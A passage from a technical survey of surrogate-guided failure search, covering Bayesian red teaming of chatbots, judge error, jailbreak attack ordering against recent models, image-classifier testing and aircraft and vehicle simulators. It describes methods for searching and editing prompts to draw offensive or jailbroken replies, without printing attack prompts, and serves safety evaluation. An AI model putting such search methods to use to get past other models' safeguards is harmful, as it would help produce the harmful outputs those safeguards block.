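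These success rates also somewhat overstate how well a real team would do on noisy problems, because Wang and colleagues judge each run by the tested input with the highest true value, and a real team may not know which input that is.

### Prompt pools with every score on file

The test functions have at most six variables, while text embeddings have hundreds. *BoLT* (Chew, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides a problem closer to red teaming. The researchers collected 5,014 instructions for solving mathematics problems and recorded the accuracy of the language model Qwen3-14B on 500 problems with each one. The model scored 81.0 percent with the best instruction, which was to use a concise, technical style, and 37.4 percent with an instruction to give only the final answer. Because the score for every instruction is known, researchers can calculate exactly how far a search's best result falls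 below the highest score in the collection.

Chew and colleagues gave each method 10 initial tests and 200 more, and represented each instruction by an embedding of 128 to 768 numbers. They report the natural logarithm of the shortfall from the best instruction. Standard acquisition functions, including EI, levelled off within 50 iterations between −3 and −5, a shortfall of about 5 to 0.7 percentage points. They were indistinguishable from random search, except that EI reached about −7 with the full embedding. Methods that searched only among the nearest neighbours of the best instruction so far did much better, reaching −10 to −15.

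Random search did reasonably well because the pool contains many good instructions. The best of 210 random picks from 5,014 ranks about 24th on average, and the picks include the top instruction only 4 percent of the time. If one prompt in a pool were far worse than all the others, the same search would nearly always miss it and have a large shortfall.

*GRAPE* (Suwandi and Yin, 2026) tests another local method on the same pool. The method first runs a few queries to learn how the score changes around the current instruction, then moves in the direction with the largest expected gain, given that the score improves. For example, suppose the predicted slope is 2 with a standard deviation of 1 in one direction, and 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1 in another. The score has a 97.7 percent chance of rising in either direction, but the expected slopes, given an improvement, are about 2.05 and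 0.21. An earlier method, MPD, uses only the chance of improvement, so it ranks the two directions equally. After each move, GRAPE tests the instruction in the pool closest to the new point.

Over 10 repetitions, GRAPE's final log shortfall averaged −13.9 with 128-dimensional embeddings and −15.7 with 768-dimensional ones. MPD reached −7.1 and −5.9, respectively. EI and random search typically levelled off between −2 and −4, which is about 14 to 2 percentage points below the best instruction.

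GRAPE's average log gaps are too low to reflect typical gaps. Accuracy on 500 problems changes in steps of 0.002, so the smallest gap above zero has a logarithm of −6.2. An average of −13.9 must include runs that found the best instruction exactly. The gap in those runs is zero, which has no logarithm, so GRAPE must have replaced it with a tiny constant. The difference between −13.9 and −15.7 depends on that constant and on how often the search found the best instruction. The share of runs that found it and the average gap in the rest would be easier to interpret.

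The query budget is also unclear. Each search started from five random instructions and ran for 200 iterations, which Suwandi and Yin list as outer iterations. One outer iteration can include 5 exploratory queries and up to 30 moves, so 200 of them could use more queries than the pool has instructions. However, GRAPE's computing time per iteration is about the same as in an experiment on attacking image classifiers, where Suwandi and Yin count individual queries. This suggests that an iteration here is a single query.

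If so, a local search can find the highest-scoring text in a real pool after testing about 4 percent of it, at least when each score is an average over 500 problems. A prompt's harmfulness may change more abruptly from one wording to the next than such an average does. Suwandi and Yin acknowledge that GRAPE can also get stuck if it starts in a poor region. Chew and colleagues add noise with a standard deviation of only 0.001, so their experiments measure the shortfall but provide almost no information about selection bias.

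Results also vary between pools. Chew and colleagues measured every candidate in three pools of 379 to 919 settings for training language models on many processors. In one pool, most methods did worse than random search. Building engineering knowledge into the surrogate's prior mean raised one method's successful runs in that pool from 0 to 5 out of 10.

### A replay for red teaming

No published experiment appears to replay EI on a pool of prompts that have all been scored for harm. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) orders 30 known attacks but stops at the first success, so it does not measure the shortfall from the true maximum. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) compares the success rates of adaptive attackers with that of the single best jailbreak in hindsight, but its attackers use bandit algorithms instead of EI.

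Researchers could run the missing experiment as follows.

1. Run each of 5,000 prompts 50 times on the tested model and store every score from the judge.
2. Replay a search with a budget of 50, 100 or 300 queries. Whenever it tests a prompt, return one of that prompt's stored scores at random.
3. At the end, record the reported score R, the average stored score s of the prompt that the search names, and the highest average P in the pool.
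4. Repeat this several hundred times for EI, random search and a local method. The average of R − s is the selection bias, and the average of P − s is the shortfall within the pool.

The first step takes 250,000 runs, but the replays need no further queries. Each replay draws from the stored scores, so the averages of those scores are the exact severities for the replay, and P is its exact maximum. Researchers could also test Wilson's rule by taking the replays where the surrogate gives a 95 percent probability that the shortfall is within ε, and checking whether it is within ε in 95 percent of them.

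The stored averages are less reliable as estimates of the tested model's real severities. If every prompt had a true failure rate of 10 percent, the highest of 5,000 averages over 50 runs would be about 28 percent. The prompts that looked most severe in the replay would then have scored high only by chance, and no surrogate could predict which ones they were. This matters little if the model fails on some prompts more than half the time, because a prompt with a true rate of 10 percent would almost never average that high. A well-defended model may have no such prompts. With 1,000 runs per prompt, the highest average would fall to about 14 percent, but scoring the pool would take five million runs.

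Scoring every input in a pool perfectly does not reveal worse inputs outside it. Qwen3-14B wrote most of the instructions in the mathematics pool, and a person might write one that scores above 81 percent. Researchers could measure part of this gap by scoring prompts from two sources, such as a language model and human experts, and letting the search use only one. If the worst prompt from the other source scored above P, the difference would be a lower bound on W − P, the part of the shortfall due to inputs missing from the pool.

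## Red-teaming experiments on language models and classifiers

Published red-teaming experiments that use a surrogate count the failures they find but do not measure how close the worst of these is to the model's true worst failure. Ru and co-authors used Bayesian optimization to attack image classifiers in 2020, and other researchers soon attacked graph and text classifiers the same way. In 2023, Lee and colleagues published Bayesian red teaming, the founding experiment on language models, which extended the approach to models that generate text and images. Their main target, the chatbot BlenderBot-3B, is far weaker than current models, so its failure rates are of historical interest, but the comparisons between search methods are still informative.

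### An objective that rewards variety

Lee and colleagues limit the repetition among the failures they count. They measure it with Self-BLEU, which is the average extent to which each text shares words and two-word phrases with the others in a set. For each test, they look for the input u that maximizes

f(u) − λg(u)

Here f(u) is the judge's score for the model's reply to u, g(u) measures how much u overlaps with the inputs that have already failed, and λ is the weight of the penalty. Computing g takes no queries, so the Gaussian process only has to predict f. Subtracting λg(u) shifts the prediction for u but leaves its standard deviation unchanged, and the usual expected-improvement formula then applies. The program raises λ by 1 percent when the failures found so far are too repetitive and lowers it by about 1 percent when they are well within the limit.

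The first version of the method selects inputs from the pool, starting with 50 random ones. The second version also edits them, as follows.

1. One Gaussian process, the selector, predicts the highest score that each input in the pool could reach after up to three word replacements. The program picks an input with a high acquisition value.
2. A separate language model proposes up to 40 replacements for each of up to 20 words in that input.
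3. A second Gaussian process, the editor, computes expected improvement for every text with one word replaced and keeps the best. It does this three times.
4. The tested model runs only the final text.

The editor can thus compare up to 2,400 texts before each query. These comparisons add computing time but use no queries. On one pool, a campaign took 13 hours with editing and 3 hours without.

### Failures found with 20,000 queries

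The table shows the share of 20,000 tests that drew an offensive reply from BlenderBot-3B, according to the classifier. The language models Bloom and OPT-66B generated the first two pools of inputs, and the other three come from dialogue datasets. "Ranking" uses no surrogate and tests the 20,000 inputs whose own text the classifier rates as most offensive. In the last two columns, the surrogate's features also include that rating.

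| Pool | Inputs | Random | Selection | Ranking | Selection with rating | Editing with rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom | 1,000,000 | 0.8% | 10.3% | 7.8% | 12.4% | 41.2% |
| OPT-66B | 500,000 | 4.2% | 11.4% | 41.5% | 52.5% | 72.3% |
| ConvAI2 | 116,000 | 1.1% | 4.3% | 4.8% | 4.8% | 45.0% |
| Empathetic Dialogues | 63,000 | 2.8% | 7.0% | 6.5% | 7.2% | 40.2% |
| Bot Adversarial Dialogue | 63,000 | 25.2% | 50.2% | 57.2% | 57.5% | 66.4% |

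The plain surrogate search beat random testing on every pool, but against BlenderBot on the OPT-66B pool, simple ranking found more than three times as many failures as the search did. The limit on repetition does not easily explain this. The search had to keep Self-BLEU below about 47, and ranking's score of 52 would have broken that limit, but the search finished at 44, so it could have allowed more repetition. Against another chatbot, GODEL-large, the search reached a failure rate of 40.8 percent on the same pool, close to ranking's 44.9 percent. A surrogate can therefore learn where this pool's failures are, though it mostly did not in the BlenderBot runs.

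Ranking can also do worse than random testing. Lee and colleagues tested GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, on a pool of 100,000 text openings with a budget of 10,000 queries. Ranking drew toxic continuations in 24.0 percent of tests, compared with 34.1 percent for random testing. Selection reached 50.6 percent, and 59.1 percent when the surrogate also used the rating as a feature. Unlike a fixed ranking, a surrogate can learn from the scores how much weight to give the rating. Since nobody knows beforehand whether ranking will help on their pool, a team that reports a benefit from Bayesian optimization should compare it with ranking as well as with random testing.

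Simple rankings of attacks still work well against newer models. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* sorts its 30 known attacks by their success rates on an earlier set of harmful requests. Against DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the first attack on the list worked for 92 percent of new requests and at least one of the first five worked for 99 percent, so a more sophisticated method could add almost nothing. Against GPT-5.2, the figures were 36 and 77 percent. Having a language model reorder the list for each request raised them only to 39 and 79 percent.

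The results for random testing also show roughly how many failures each pool contains, and so what share of them a search found. About 8,000 of the million Bloom inputs fail, and selection found 2,060 of them, about a quarter, after testing 2 percent of the pool. Even perfect selection could not have exceeded about 40 percent in the table, because at most 8,000 or so of the 20,000 queries could have produced failures. On Empathetic Dialogues, selection found about 79 percent of the failing inputs after testing a third of the pool, but on OPT-66B it found about 11 percent after testing 4 percent of the pool.

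This ceiling does not apply to editing, which creates inputs outside the pool. The ConvAI2 pool has roughly 1,300 failing inputs, but the editing search produced 9,000 failures, so many more failures lie within three words of a pool input than in the pool itself. That is a good reason to doubt any safety claim based on the pool alone, although we cannot tell from the count whether any edited input was worse than the worst one in the pool.

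### The missing gap to the maximum

Lee and colleagues changed the incumbent to suit their goal, from the best value so far to the highest value of min(f, 0) − λg among the tested inputs. Any score f above 0, the threshold for an offensive reply, therefore counts as 0.

For example, suppose there is no penalty and the worst reply so far scored 0.9. Input A has a predicted score of 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and input B has a predicted score of 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.4.

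| Incumbent | EI of input A | EI of input B | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (ordinary) | below 10⁻⁹ | 0.003 | B |
| 0 (capped) | 0.300 | 0.214 | A |

The ordinary rule tests B, which has about a 2 percent chance of beating 0.9. The capped rule tests A, which will almost certainly fail but has practically no chance of becoming the new worst case.

If two inputs are both almost certain to fail, the capped rule ranks the one with the higher predicted score first. But its incumbent never rises above 0, so finding a severe failure doesn't lower the value the rule assigns to mild ones. Only the penalty on repetition discourages the search from staying in a mildly bad region that still contains untested inputs predicted to fail.

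Lee and colleagues had the data to compare the highest score each search found with the highest in the pool, but the comparison appears in neither the main results nor the appendices. Two of their baselines generate new inputs by imitating those that failed, which required the chatbot's reply to every input in the pool. On the Bloom pool, this took a million queries on top of the 20,000 in the budget. The chatbot used greedy decoding, which always produces the same reply to the same input, so the highest score among these replies is the pool's exact maximum. In the GPT-3 experiment, the search looked up continuations and scores that a public dataset already contained.

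The share of failures found gives a rough estimate of the chance of finding the worst one. If the worst Bloom input were as easy to find as the average failing input, selection would have had about a 26 percent chance of finding it, compared with 2 percent for random testing. The true chance could be higher because the search selects inputs with high predicted scores, or much lower if the worst input looks nothing like the other failures.

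### Judge error in a guided search

Since BlenderBot-3B gave the same reply every time, luck could not inflate the highest score in these experiments, but the classifier's own mistakes could.

The effect resembles the optimizer's curse, with the judge's consistent errors in place of random noise. Suppose a team scores all 1,000 inputs in a pool and reports the input with the highest score. Each score is the input's real harm plus a fixed judge error. The two are independent and normal with mean 0, and the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5. The table gives averages over many such pools.

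| Standard deviation of real harm | Highest score | Real harm of that input | Judge error in its score | Worst real harm in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 (poorly defended model) | 3.62 | 2.90 | 0.72 | 3.24 |
| 0.25 (well-defended model) | 1.81 | 0.36 | 1.45 | 0.81 |

Judge error makes up a fifth of the highest score for the poorly defended model and four fifths for the well-defended one, because the well-defended model's inputs differ less in real harm than in the judge's scoring errors. So the better a model's defences are, the more likely a search's top result is a mistake by the judge. In both rows, the input the team reports as the worst is also less harmful than the true worst in the pool, even though the team has scored every input.

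A surrogate can add to the problem. Suppose a judge flags every reply that quotes a slur, including replies that condemn it. These false positives occur on similar prompts, so the surrogate cannot distinguish them from a region of real failures, and the search uses queries there that could have found something worse. If the judge instead misses a type of harm, its low scores steer the search away from that harm.

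Lee and colleagues checked their classifier by paying three people to rate each of 500 dialogues per method, sampled at random from the tests on the ConvAI2 pool. They counted a dialogue as offensive if at least two raters did. The table's last column is calculated from their counts.

| Method | Classifier flagged | Raters found offensive | Both | Share of flagged dialogues confirmed | Share of harmless dialogues flagged |
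|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating a few failures | 55 | 48 | 21 | 38.2% | 7.5% |
| Model fine-tuned on failures | 89 | 48 | 25 | 28.1% | 14.2% |
| Bayesian search with editing | 224 | 186 | 131 | 58.5% | 29.6% |

Lee and colleagues took the higher confirmation rate as evidence that the search had not badly overfitted the classifier. However, that rate rises whenever a sample contains more real failures, even if the classifier is just as likely to misjudge harmless text. The last column avoids this problem by giving the share of harmless dialogues that the classifier wrongly flagged. That share was 30 percent for the search, two to four times the share for the other methods. The search may have exploited the classifier's weaknesses, or it may have produced more borderline dialogues. Either way, the search clearly found more real failures, 186 against 48, but about 40 percent of its flagged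 dialogues were false alarms. Nobody rated the highest-scoring dialogues separately, so their error rate is unknown.

The classifier also scores the input and the reply together, so an offensive input can raise the score of a harmless reply. The raters judged the whole dialogue too, so their check would not have caught this. When Lee and colleagues removed offensive inputs from the Bloom pool and allowed only inoffensive edits, the failure rate of the editing search fell from 41.2 to 15.6 percent. Part of the fall probably reflects fewer offensive replies, since rude messages do provoke rude replies. The 15.6 percent rate is still 26 times the rate for random tests on the same filtered pool, and is better evidence than the 41.2 percent rate that the method finds faults in the chatbot.

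False alarms can be far more common than in this check. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people confirmed only 1,437 of the 6,642 outputs that a judge had flagged, or 22 percent (the paper's text assigns the two percentages to the wrong groups). The Best-of-N attack made up to 10,000 attempts per request, and another attack used a judge's scores directly in its optimization. The paper suggests multiplying an attack's success rate by the share of flagged outputs that are real. This is sensible for a rate, but it cannot correct a worst case, which is a single output that is either harmful or not.

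Teams should check several flagged outputs, not just the top-scoring one. If each flagged output had an independent 22 percent chance of being a real failure, checking only the top one would usually turn up a false alarm, but checking ten would turn up at least one real failure 92 percent of the time. The ten should differ from one another, because a judge tends to make the same error on near-copies.

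A second judge can expose mistakes peculiar to the first, but not mistakes the two share. *Red-Bandit* (2025) describes a system that learns which style of attack works best on a given model, using the safety classifier Llama Guard as its judge. The paper argues that the system did not overfit to Llama Guard because it also did well under independent evaluations. *REPRO* (2026), which evolves prompts over many rounds, uses one judge both to guide the search and to report its success. It stops as soon as that judge accepts an output, so the chance of a false success grows with each attempt. If a judge wrongly accepts 1 percent of harmless outputs, independently each time, 50 attempts on a model that produces only harmless outputs will yield a false success 39 percent of the time.

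*MultiBreak* (2026) reduces dependence on any one judge by running each attack on several models and averaging the verdicts of several judges. It keeps attacks with a high average for further training and treats disagreement, measured by the standard deviation of the verdicts, as a sign that an attack is worth exploring. Averaging dilutes an error that only one judge makes. But if the verdicts are yes-or-no, their standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the average (the share of positive verdicts), so it adds no information beyond the average. It can be the same whether the judges disagree about an attack or the attack works on only half of the models.

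### Image classifiers and a sparse Gaussian process

Testing an image classifier avoids some of these problems because a program can check whether the predicted class has changed. *Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes* (Duan, Che and Yang, 2026) presents BayesWarp, which starts from a correctly classified image and looks for small changes that alter the prediction.

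1. A saliency method, which estimates how much each pixel influences the prediction, marks the important regions of the image.
2. A coarse grid over those regions defines the possible changes. It has one cell for handwritten digits, four for small colour photographs and sixteen for larger ones, and the search sets one number per cell.
3. The program picks a wrong class as its target, beginning with the one the network considers most likely. The objective rewards confidence in that class and penalizes confidence in the original one.
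4. A sparse Gaussian process predicts the objective. It summarizes all the results with 64 to 256 representative points, which avoids the steep growth in computing time of an exact fit.
5. The program draws 32 random changes, tests the one with the highest upper confidence bound (the prediction plus one standard deviation) and updates the surrogate.

Duan and colleagues tested six networks on three datasets. They used 100 starting images per dataset, allowed 10,000 changes per image and repeated each experiment five times. They compared BayesWarp with ADAPT, NSGen and SUNTest, three existing methods that look for inputs that activate particular neurons, using two of the three on each dataset. One version of BayesWarp found 5,604 failures in ResNet50, a widely used photograph classifier, compared with about 4,390 for NSGen and 2,840 for ADAPT. It found at least one failure for every starting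 photograph, but for only about half of the starting images of digits.

BayesWarp also differs from the other methods in where it changes the image, so these comparisons do not isolate the surrogate's effect. Duan and colleagues therefore ran a version that keeps the important regions but picks changes at random. It found only 280 failures on ResNet50, which would make the surrogate responsible for a twentyfold gain. But on all six networks, the random version's count is 5 percent of the full method's, to the last printed digit. Six separate experiments would hardly ever agree so closely, so this gain needs an independent rerun before anyone relies on it. The published code makes a rerun possible.

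Even if the gain is real, it would not carry over directly to language models. The saliency methods usually need access to the network's internals, which a red team with only query access does not have. The surrogate also has at most sixteen variables, while a text embedding has hundreds.

The study does not measure a worst case either, because it counts any change of class as one failure. Confusing two breeds of dog counts the same as confusing a dog with a truck. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that some failures may be confusions between closely related classes. In 7 percent of BayesWarp's failures, an automated comparison rated the altered image as having low similarity to the original, so the new prediction may sometimes have been right.

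### Surrogates on newer language models

*ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies a Gaussian process to models released in 2025. Models often fail the same questions, so the method takes its prior from other models' results, which gives the surrogate useful predictions before the first query. The method then tests the input with the most uncertain score among those the surrogate predicts the model will fail. In the earlier example, with a threshold of 0, this rule would pick input B because of its larger standard deviation, whether or not B could score worse than the worst input so far.

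The main target was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a budget of 100 questions. On yes-or-no questions that need several steps of reasoning, Gemini wrongly answered 48.0 percent of the questions the surrogate picked and 17.3 percent of those picked at random. On school mathematics, the figures were 30.0 and 7.0 percent.

Huang and colleagues also had a stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, write new questions. The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Flash failed them.

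| Instructions to the question writer | Reasoning | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 30.3% | 7.3% |
| Random examples to imitate | 22.3% | 6.3% |
| Examples the surrogate expected to fail | 40.3% | 27.7% |
| The same kind of examples, moved to a new topic | 26.0% | 31.3% |

The second and third rows use the same instructions and differ only in the examples, so the surrogate's choice of examples accounts for the gain between them. When each question had a new topic, however, the guided method did worse on reasoning than a writer with no guidance. It did better when the target was OpenAI's GPT-5, where the failure rate on reasoning was 17.2 percent with guidance and 5.1 percent without.

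A prior from other models can mislead if those models fail in different ways from the target. When Huang and colleagues used poorly matched models to estimate a target's average failure rate, the error grew by up to a factor of 100. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) reports that weak surrogates gave little or no advantage over uniform random sampling for estimating a model's average error.

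Judge error took a different form in this study because the same model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote the questions and supplied the reference answers. Huang and colleagues solved 80 generated questions themselves and found that 8 of the reference answers were wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same wrong answer on 5 of those 8, so the automatic comparison would have counted them as successes. On another, it reached the right answer through flawed reasoning. Most of the errors therefore hid failures, which would make Gemini 2.5 Flash look more reliable than it is.

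Every failure in this study is a wrong answer and scores 1, the highest possible score. When the surrogate picked from the existing questions, the first failure came after three or four tests. The other 96 or so tests can find more failures, and more varied ones, but the scores cannot show that any later failure is worse than the first.

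## Failure search in aircraft and vehicle simulators

Engineers used Gaussian processes to look for failures in simulated cars and aircraft before red teams applied them to chatbots. They call finding an input that makes a system violate a stated requirement "falsification". Their simulators usually have few inputs and often return the same result when an input is repeated, so it is easier to see what a search has missed. Some of their methods also estimate how much of the input space leads to failure, which EI does not do.

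### Robustness scores

A falsification search needs a score that measures how close each test came to a failure. Silvetti, Policriti and Bortolussi (2017), in *An Active Learning Approach to the Falsification of Black Box Cyber-Physical Systems*, use a standard score called robustness. Robustness is positive when the system meets the requirement and negative when the system violates it, and its size is the margin. If a car's speed must stay below 120 km/h, a run that peaks at 113 has a robustness of 7, and a run that peaks at 126 has a robustness of −6. A falsification search looks for the lowest robustness, so robustness with its sign reversed serves as the severity.

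The score guides the search before it has found any failure, but it can mislead. For a requirement with two conditions, robustness is the smaller of the two margins. Suppose the car must stay below 120 km/h and its engine below 4,750 revolutions per minute, and a run peaks at 100 km/h and 4,700 revolutions per minute. The margins are 20 and 50, so the score is 20 and depends only on the car's speed, although the engine came proportionally much closer to its limit. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes ForeSee, a tool that avoids comparing margins in different units.

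A single negative score shows that the requirement does not hold. Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021) ask in *PART-X* what engineers can conclude if the budget runs out and every score was positive. This is hard to answer because a guided search saves tests by neglecting regions that look safe.

### Part-X

Part-X tries to answer this question by dividing the input space into parts and deciding which of them are safe. It works as follows.

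1. The program starts with the whole input space as one undecided part.
2. In each undecided part, it runs some evenly spread tests, fits a Gaussian process to that part alone, and chooses further tests by EI.
3. It finds the lowest value of μ − 1.96σ and the highest value of μ + 1.96σ in the part, where μ is the predicted robustness and σ its standard deviation.
4. If the lowest value is above zero, it classifies the part as safe. If the highest value is below zero, it classifies the part as failing. Otherwise, it cuts the part in half along a randomly chosen variable.
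5. It keeps testing the classified parts, mostly where the surrogate gives failure a higher probability, and reopens any part whose bounds no longer support its label.
6. It stops when the budget runs out, or when every part has a label or is too small to cut. It then estimates the failing volume, which is the size of the region where the surrogate predicts a violation.

For example, suppose the riskiest input in a part has a predicted robustness of 3. If the standard deviation is 1, the lower bound is 1.04 and the part counts as safe, but if the standard deviation is 2, the bound falls to −0.92 and the part stays undecided.

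Separate surrogates let the length scale differ between parts, so the method can handle a system that behaves smoothly in one region and erratically in another. They also give EI a separate incumbent in each part, so a severe failure in one part does not stop the search from looking for milder failures in another.

Pedrielli and colleagues first tested Part-X on three functions of two variables, running it 50 times on each function with up to 5,000 tests per run. They compared its estimates with one random sample of 150,000 points. The table converts their results to shares of the input space.

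| Function | Failing share, random sample | Failing share, Part-X surrogate | Parts that Part-X did not clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenbrock | 40.7% | 40.7% | 47.5% |
| Goldstein-Price | 7.6% | 7.6% | 29.4% |
| Himmelblau | 17.0% | 17.7% | 32.0% |

The surrogate's estimates are close to those from random sampling. But on the Goldstein-Price function, the share of the space that Part-X had left undecided or labelled as failing (last column) was almost four times the share that actually fails. On the Himmelblau function, the surrogate's estimate differs from the random-sampling estimate by 0.6 percentage points, about six times the latter's standard error. The 50 Part-X estimates barely differed from one another, so comparing them would not have revealed this error.

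### The F-16 experiment

The second test used a simulated F-16 with an automatic system for avoiding the ground. The inputs were the aircraft's initial roll, pitch and yaw angles. The aircraft had to stay above the ground for 15 seconds, so robustness was its lowest altitude during the flight, in feet. Pedrielli and colleagues ran Part-X 50 times from each starting altitude, with up to 5,000 tests per run, and compared the results with those of 250,000 random tests.

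| Starting altitude (feet) | Part-X runs that found a crash | Random runs that found a crash | Lowest altitude, Part-X | Lowest altitude, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,300 | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | −38.46 | −38.37 |
| 2,338.0 | 35 of 50 | 15 of 50 | −0.45 | −0.33 |
| 2,338.2 | 23 of 50 | 6 of 50 | −0.25 | −0.13 |
| 2,338.4 | 4 of 50 | 0 of 50 | −0.04 | 0.07 |
| 2,338.5 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
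| 2,350 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 11.62 | 11.68 |

Part-X found crashes more often than random testing when they were rare. In 250,000 random tests from 2,338.4 feet, the aircraft never crashed, which would wrongly suggest that it couldn't. Part-X did find a crash from that height, but in only 4 of its 50 runs. The two methods gave almost the same answer about how bad the worst flight could be, since the lowest altitude Part-X found was never more than 0.12 feet below the lowest from random testing.

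The estimates of the failing volume are harder to interpret. Six random runs found a crash from 2,338.2 feet, so at least 6 of the 250,000 random tests (0.0024 percent) failed. The published estimate for random testing is 7.75 × 10⁻⁷, about thirty times lower. It appears to be a volume in the units of the three angles rather than a share of the input space, so it is not a probability. The two methods' estimates can still be compared with each other.

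On that basis, Part-X's estimate at 2,338.2 feet was about five times the random one. Part-X's estimate fell by only 8 percent from 2,338.4 to 2,338.5 feet, although the lowest altitudes suggest that crashes stop between those two heights. Near the limit, the surrogate seems to have classified as crashes some flights that barely cleared the ground, which makes the aircraft look less safe than it is. Part-X's confidence intervals from 2,338.5 to 2,350 feet include zero, and Pedrielli and colleagues leave the engineer to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

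### What the guarantee covers

Pedrielli and colleagues prove limits on the volume that Part-X misclassifies. The proof assumes that the kernel settings are known, that the initial surrogate passes cross-validation, and that robustness is bounded and smooth within each region. It builds on a general result from learning theory, which limits the misclassified share of a part with n tests to

(ln(1/p) + ln(1/α) + 2 ln n + 1) / n

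Here α is the accepted risk that the limit fails, and p is a probability that comes from the surrogate. Even when p is 1, its most favourable value, and α is 0.05, the limit is 24 percent after 50 tests and 3.3 percent after 500. Such results normally also require independent random tests, but Part-X chooses many of its tests by EI, so it is unclear whether the limit applies.

The misclassified volume also doesn't measure severity, because even a small one may contain the worst failure, as in the hidden-spike argument. Pedrielli and colleagues describe the failing volume as the probability that a failing input exists, but the two are different. An aircraft with one tiny crash region certainly has a failing input, even if its failing volume is nearly zero.

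### Bayesian safety validation

Part-X measures volume, so it treats every input as equally likely. An aircraft's certifier cares more about the probability of failure in normal operation. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* estimates this probability using an operational model, a distribution of how often each input occurs in use. The method only requires a pass-or-fail result from each simulated test. A Gaussian process predicts the probability of failure at every input, and an S-shaped curve keeps its predictions between 0 and 1.

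Each round runs three tests, and a different acquisition rule picks each one.

- The exploration rule picks the input where the surrogate is most uncertain.
- The boundary rule picks an input where the predicted failure probability q is close to 0.5. It maximizes q(1 − q) plus a small bonus for uncertainty.
- The sampling rule draws an input at random from the operational model, but only from the region where the surrogate predicts failure.

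The first two rules initially favour inputs that are common in operation. This preference fades, so the search eventually covers the whole space.

After the last round, the program evaluates the surrogate on a grid of 250,000 points, without running more simulations. To estimate the probability of failure, it adds up the operational likelihood of the points where the surrogate predicts a failure and divides by the total likelihood of all points. This is a form of importance sampling, which draws inputs from a convenient distribution and reweights them to match the real one. The weights correct for where the points are but not for errors in the surrogate, so the estimate leaves out any failing region that the surrogate misses.

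Moss and colleagues tested the method on three problems with two variables and known failure probabilities. After 999 tests, its estimates were within 1 percent of the true probability on all three. The same surrogate with uniform random tests gave errors of 26, 17 and 5 percent. A plain grid of tests was much worse on the first two problems but came within 0.3 percent on the third, so the advantage depends on the shape of the failing region.

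They also tried the rules separately on the second problem, which has two separate failing squares, with 90 tests per run.

| Rules used | Tests that failed | Error in the failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration only | 4% | 4% |
| Boundary only | 41% | 94% |
| Sampling only | 71% | 22% |
| All three | 30% | 4% |

The rule that found the most failures estimated their probability poorly, and the boundary rule alone tended to keep testing in one failing region. The exploration rule alone estimated the probability almost as well as all three rules together, although few of its tests failed.

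The main application was a neural network that detects runways for an autonomous cargo aircraft. A flight simulator generated images for different glide-slope angles and distances to the runway, and a test failed if the network did not detect the runway. Of the 999 tests, 571 failed, and the estimated probability of failure in operation was 0.58 percent. The same number of random samples from the operational model would have produced about six failures. Random sampling would need about 17,000 tests to estimate a probability of 0.58 percent with a standard error of a tenth of that value, while the surrogate's estimate settled after about 400.

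A stable estimate can still be wrong, and nobody knows the network's true failure rate. Moss and colleagues stress that the estimate depends heavily on the operational model, which they had not fitted to flight data. In 2023, the method was supplementing the aircraft's certification process with the US Federal Aviation Administration.

### Why EI would choose different tests

Suppose any severity above 0 is a failure and the worst failure so far has a severity of 0.9. Input A has a predicted severity of 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and input B has a predicted severity of 0 with a standard deviation of 0.2. EI selects A because A's EI is about 0.0004, roughly 3,000 times B's EI of about 0.0000001. The boundary rule selects B because B has an even chance of failing, while A will almost certainly fail and testing it would add almost nothing to the map of failures.

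EI therefore leaves the edges of mild failure regions poorly mapped, which makes its surrogate a weak basis for estimating how often a system fails. The boundary rule is less suited to a red team that wants the worst case, because it uses tests on inputs that barely fail. Pedrielli and colleagues chose that emphasis, arguing that engineers want to know about every violation, however slight.

### Cheap and expensive simulations

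Some simulators can run a less accurate version of each test that takes less computation. Sinha, Nikdel and colleagues (2024), in *Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling*, use this at Waymo, a company that develops self-driving cars. Their pool contained 44,911 segments of recorded driving, each described by an embedding of 12 numbers. A full test simulated a segment 32 times and recorded the time to collision, a measure of how close the car came to crashing. The segment's score was the 25th percentile of these times, and the worst 1 percent of segments counted as failures. The less accurate test used only 5 of the 32 simulations, and so took 5/32 of the computation.

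The surrogate gives each segment a failure probability q. The search picks the test with the largest expected reduction, per unit of effort, in the average of q(1 − q) over the whole pool. This average is an upper limit on the variance of the surrogate's estimate of the failure rate. The search picks a lower-effort test over a full one if the lower-effort test's expected reduction is more than 5/32 of the full test's.

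The search had a budget equal to 50 full tests. Sinha and colleagues then used the surrogate to draw about 2,250 segments for full tests, with riskier segments more likely to be drawn, and reweighted the results. A segment that was ten times as likely to be drawn as under uniform sampling counted for a tenth as much. Because this step uses real test results, its estimate of the failure rate is unbiased even if the surrogate is wrong. However, a bad surrogate makes the estimate erratic. Failures to which it assigns almost no probability are seldom sampled, so most campaigns would report too low a rate and a few would report one far too high.

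The table shows the share of all failing segments that entered the final sample, and the variance of the estimated rate divided by the square of the true rate.

| Method | Failures found | Relative variance |
|---|---|---|
| No surrogate, random weights | 4.8% | 0.135 |
| Surrogate, random full tests | 36.8% | 0.057 |
| Surrogate, chosen full tests | 38.8% | 0.010 |
| Surrogate, random tests, cheap and full | 46.0% | 0.014 |
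| Surrogate, chosen tests, cheap and full | 51.1% | 0.009 |

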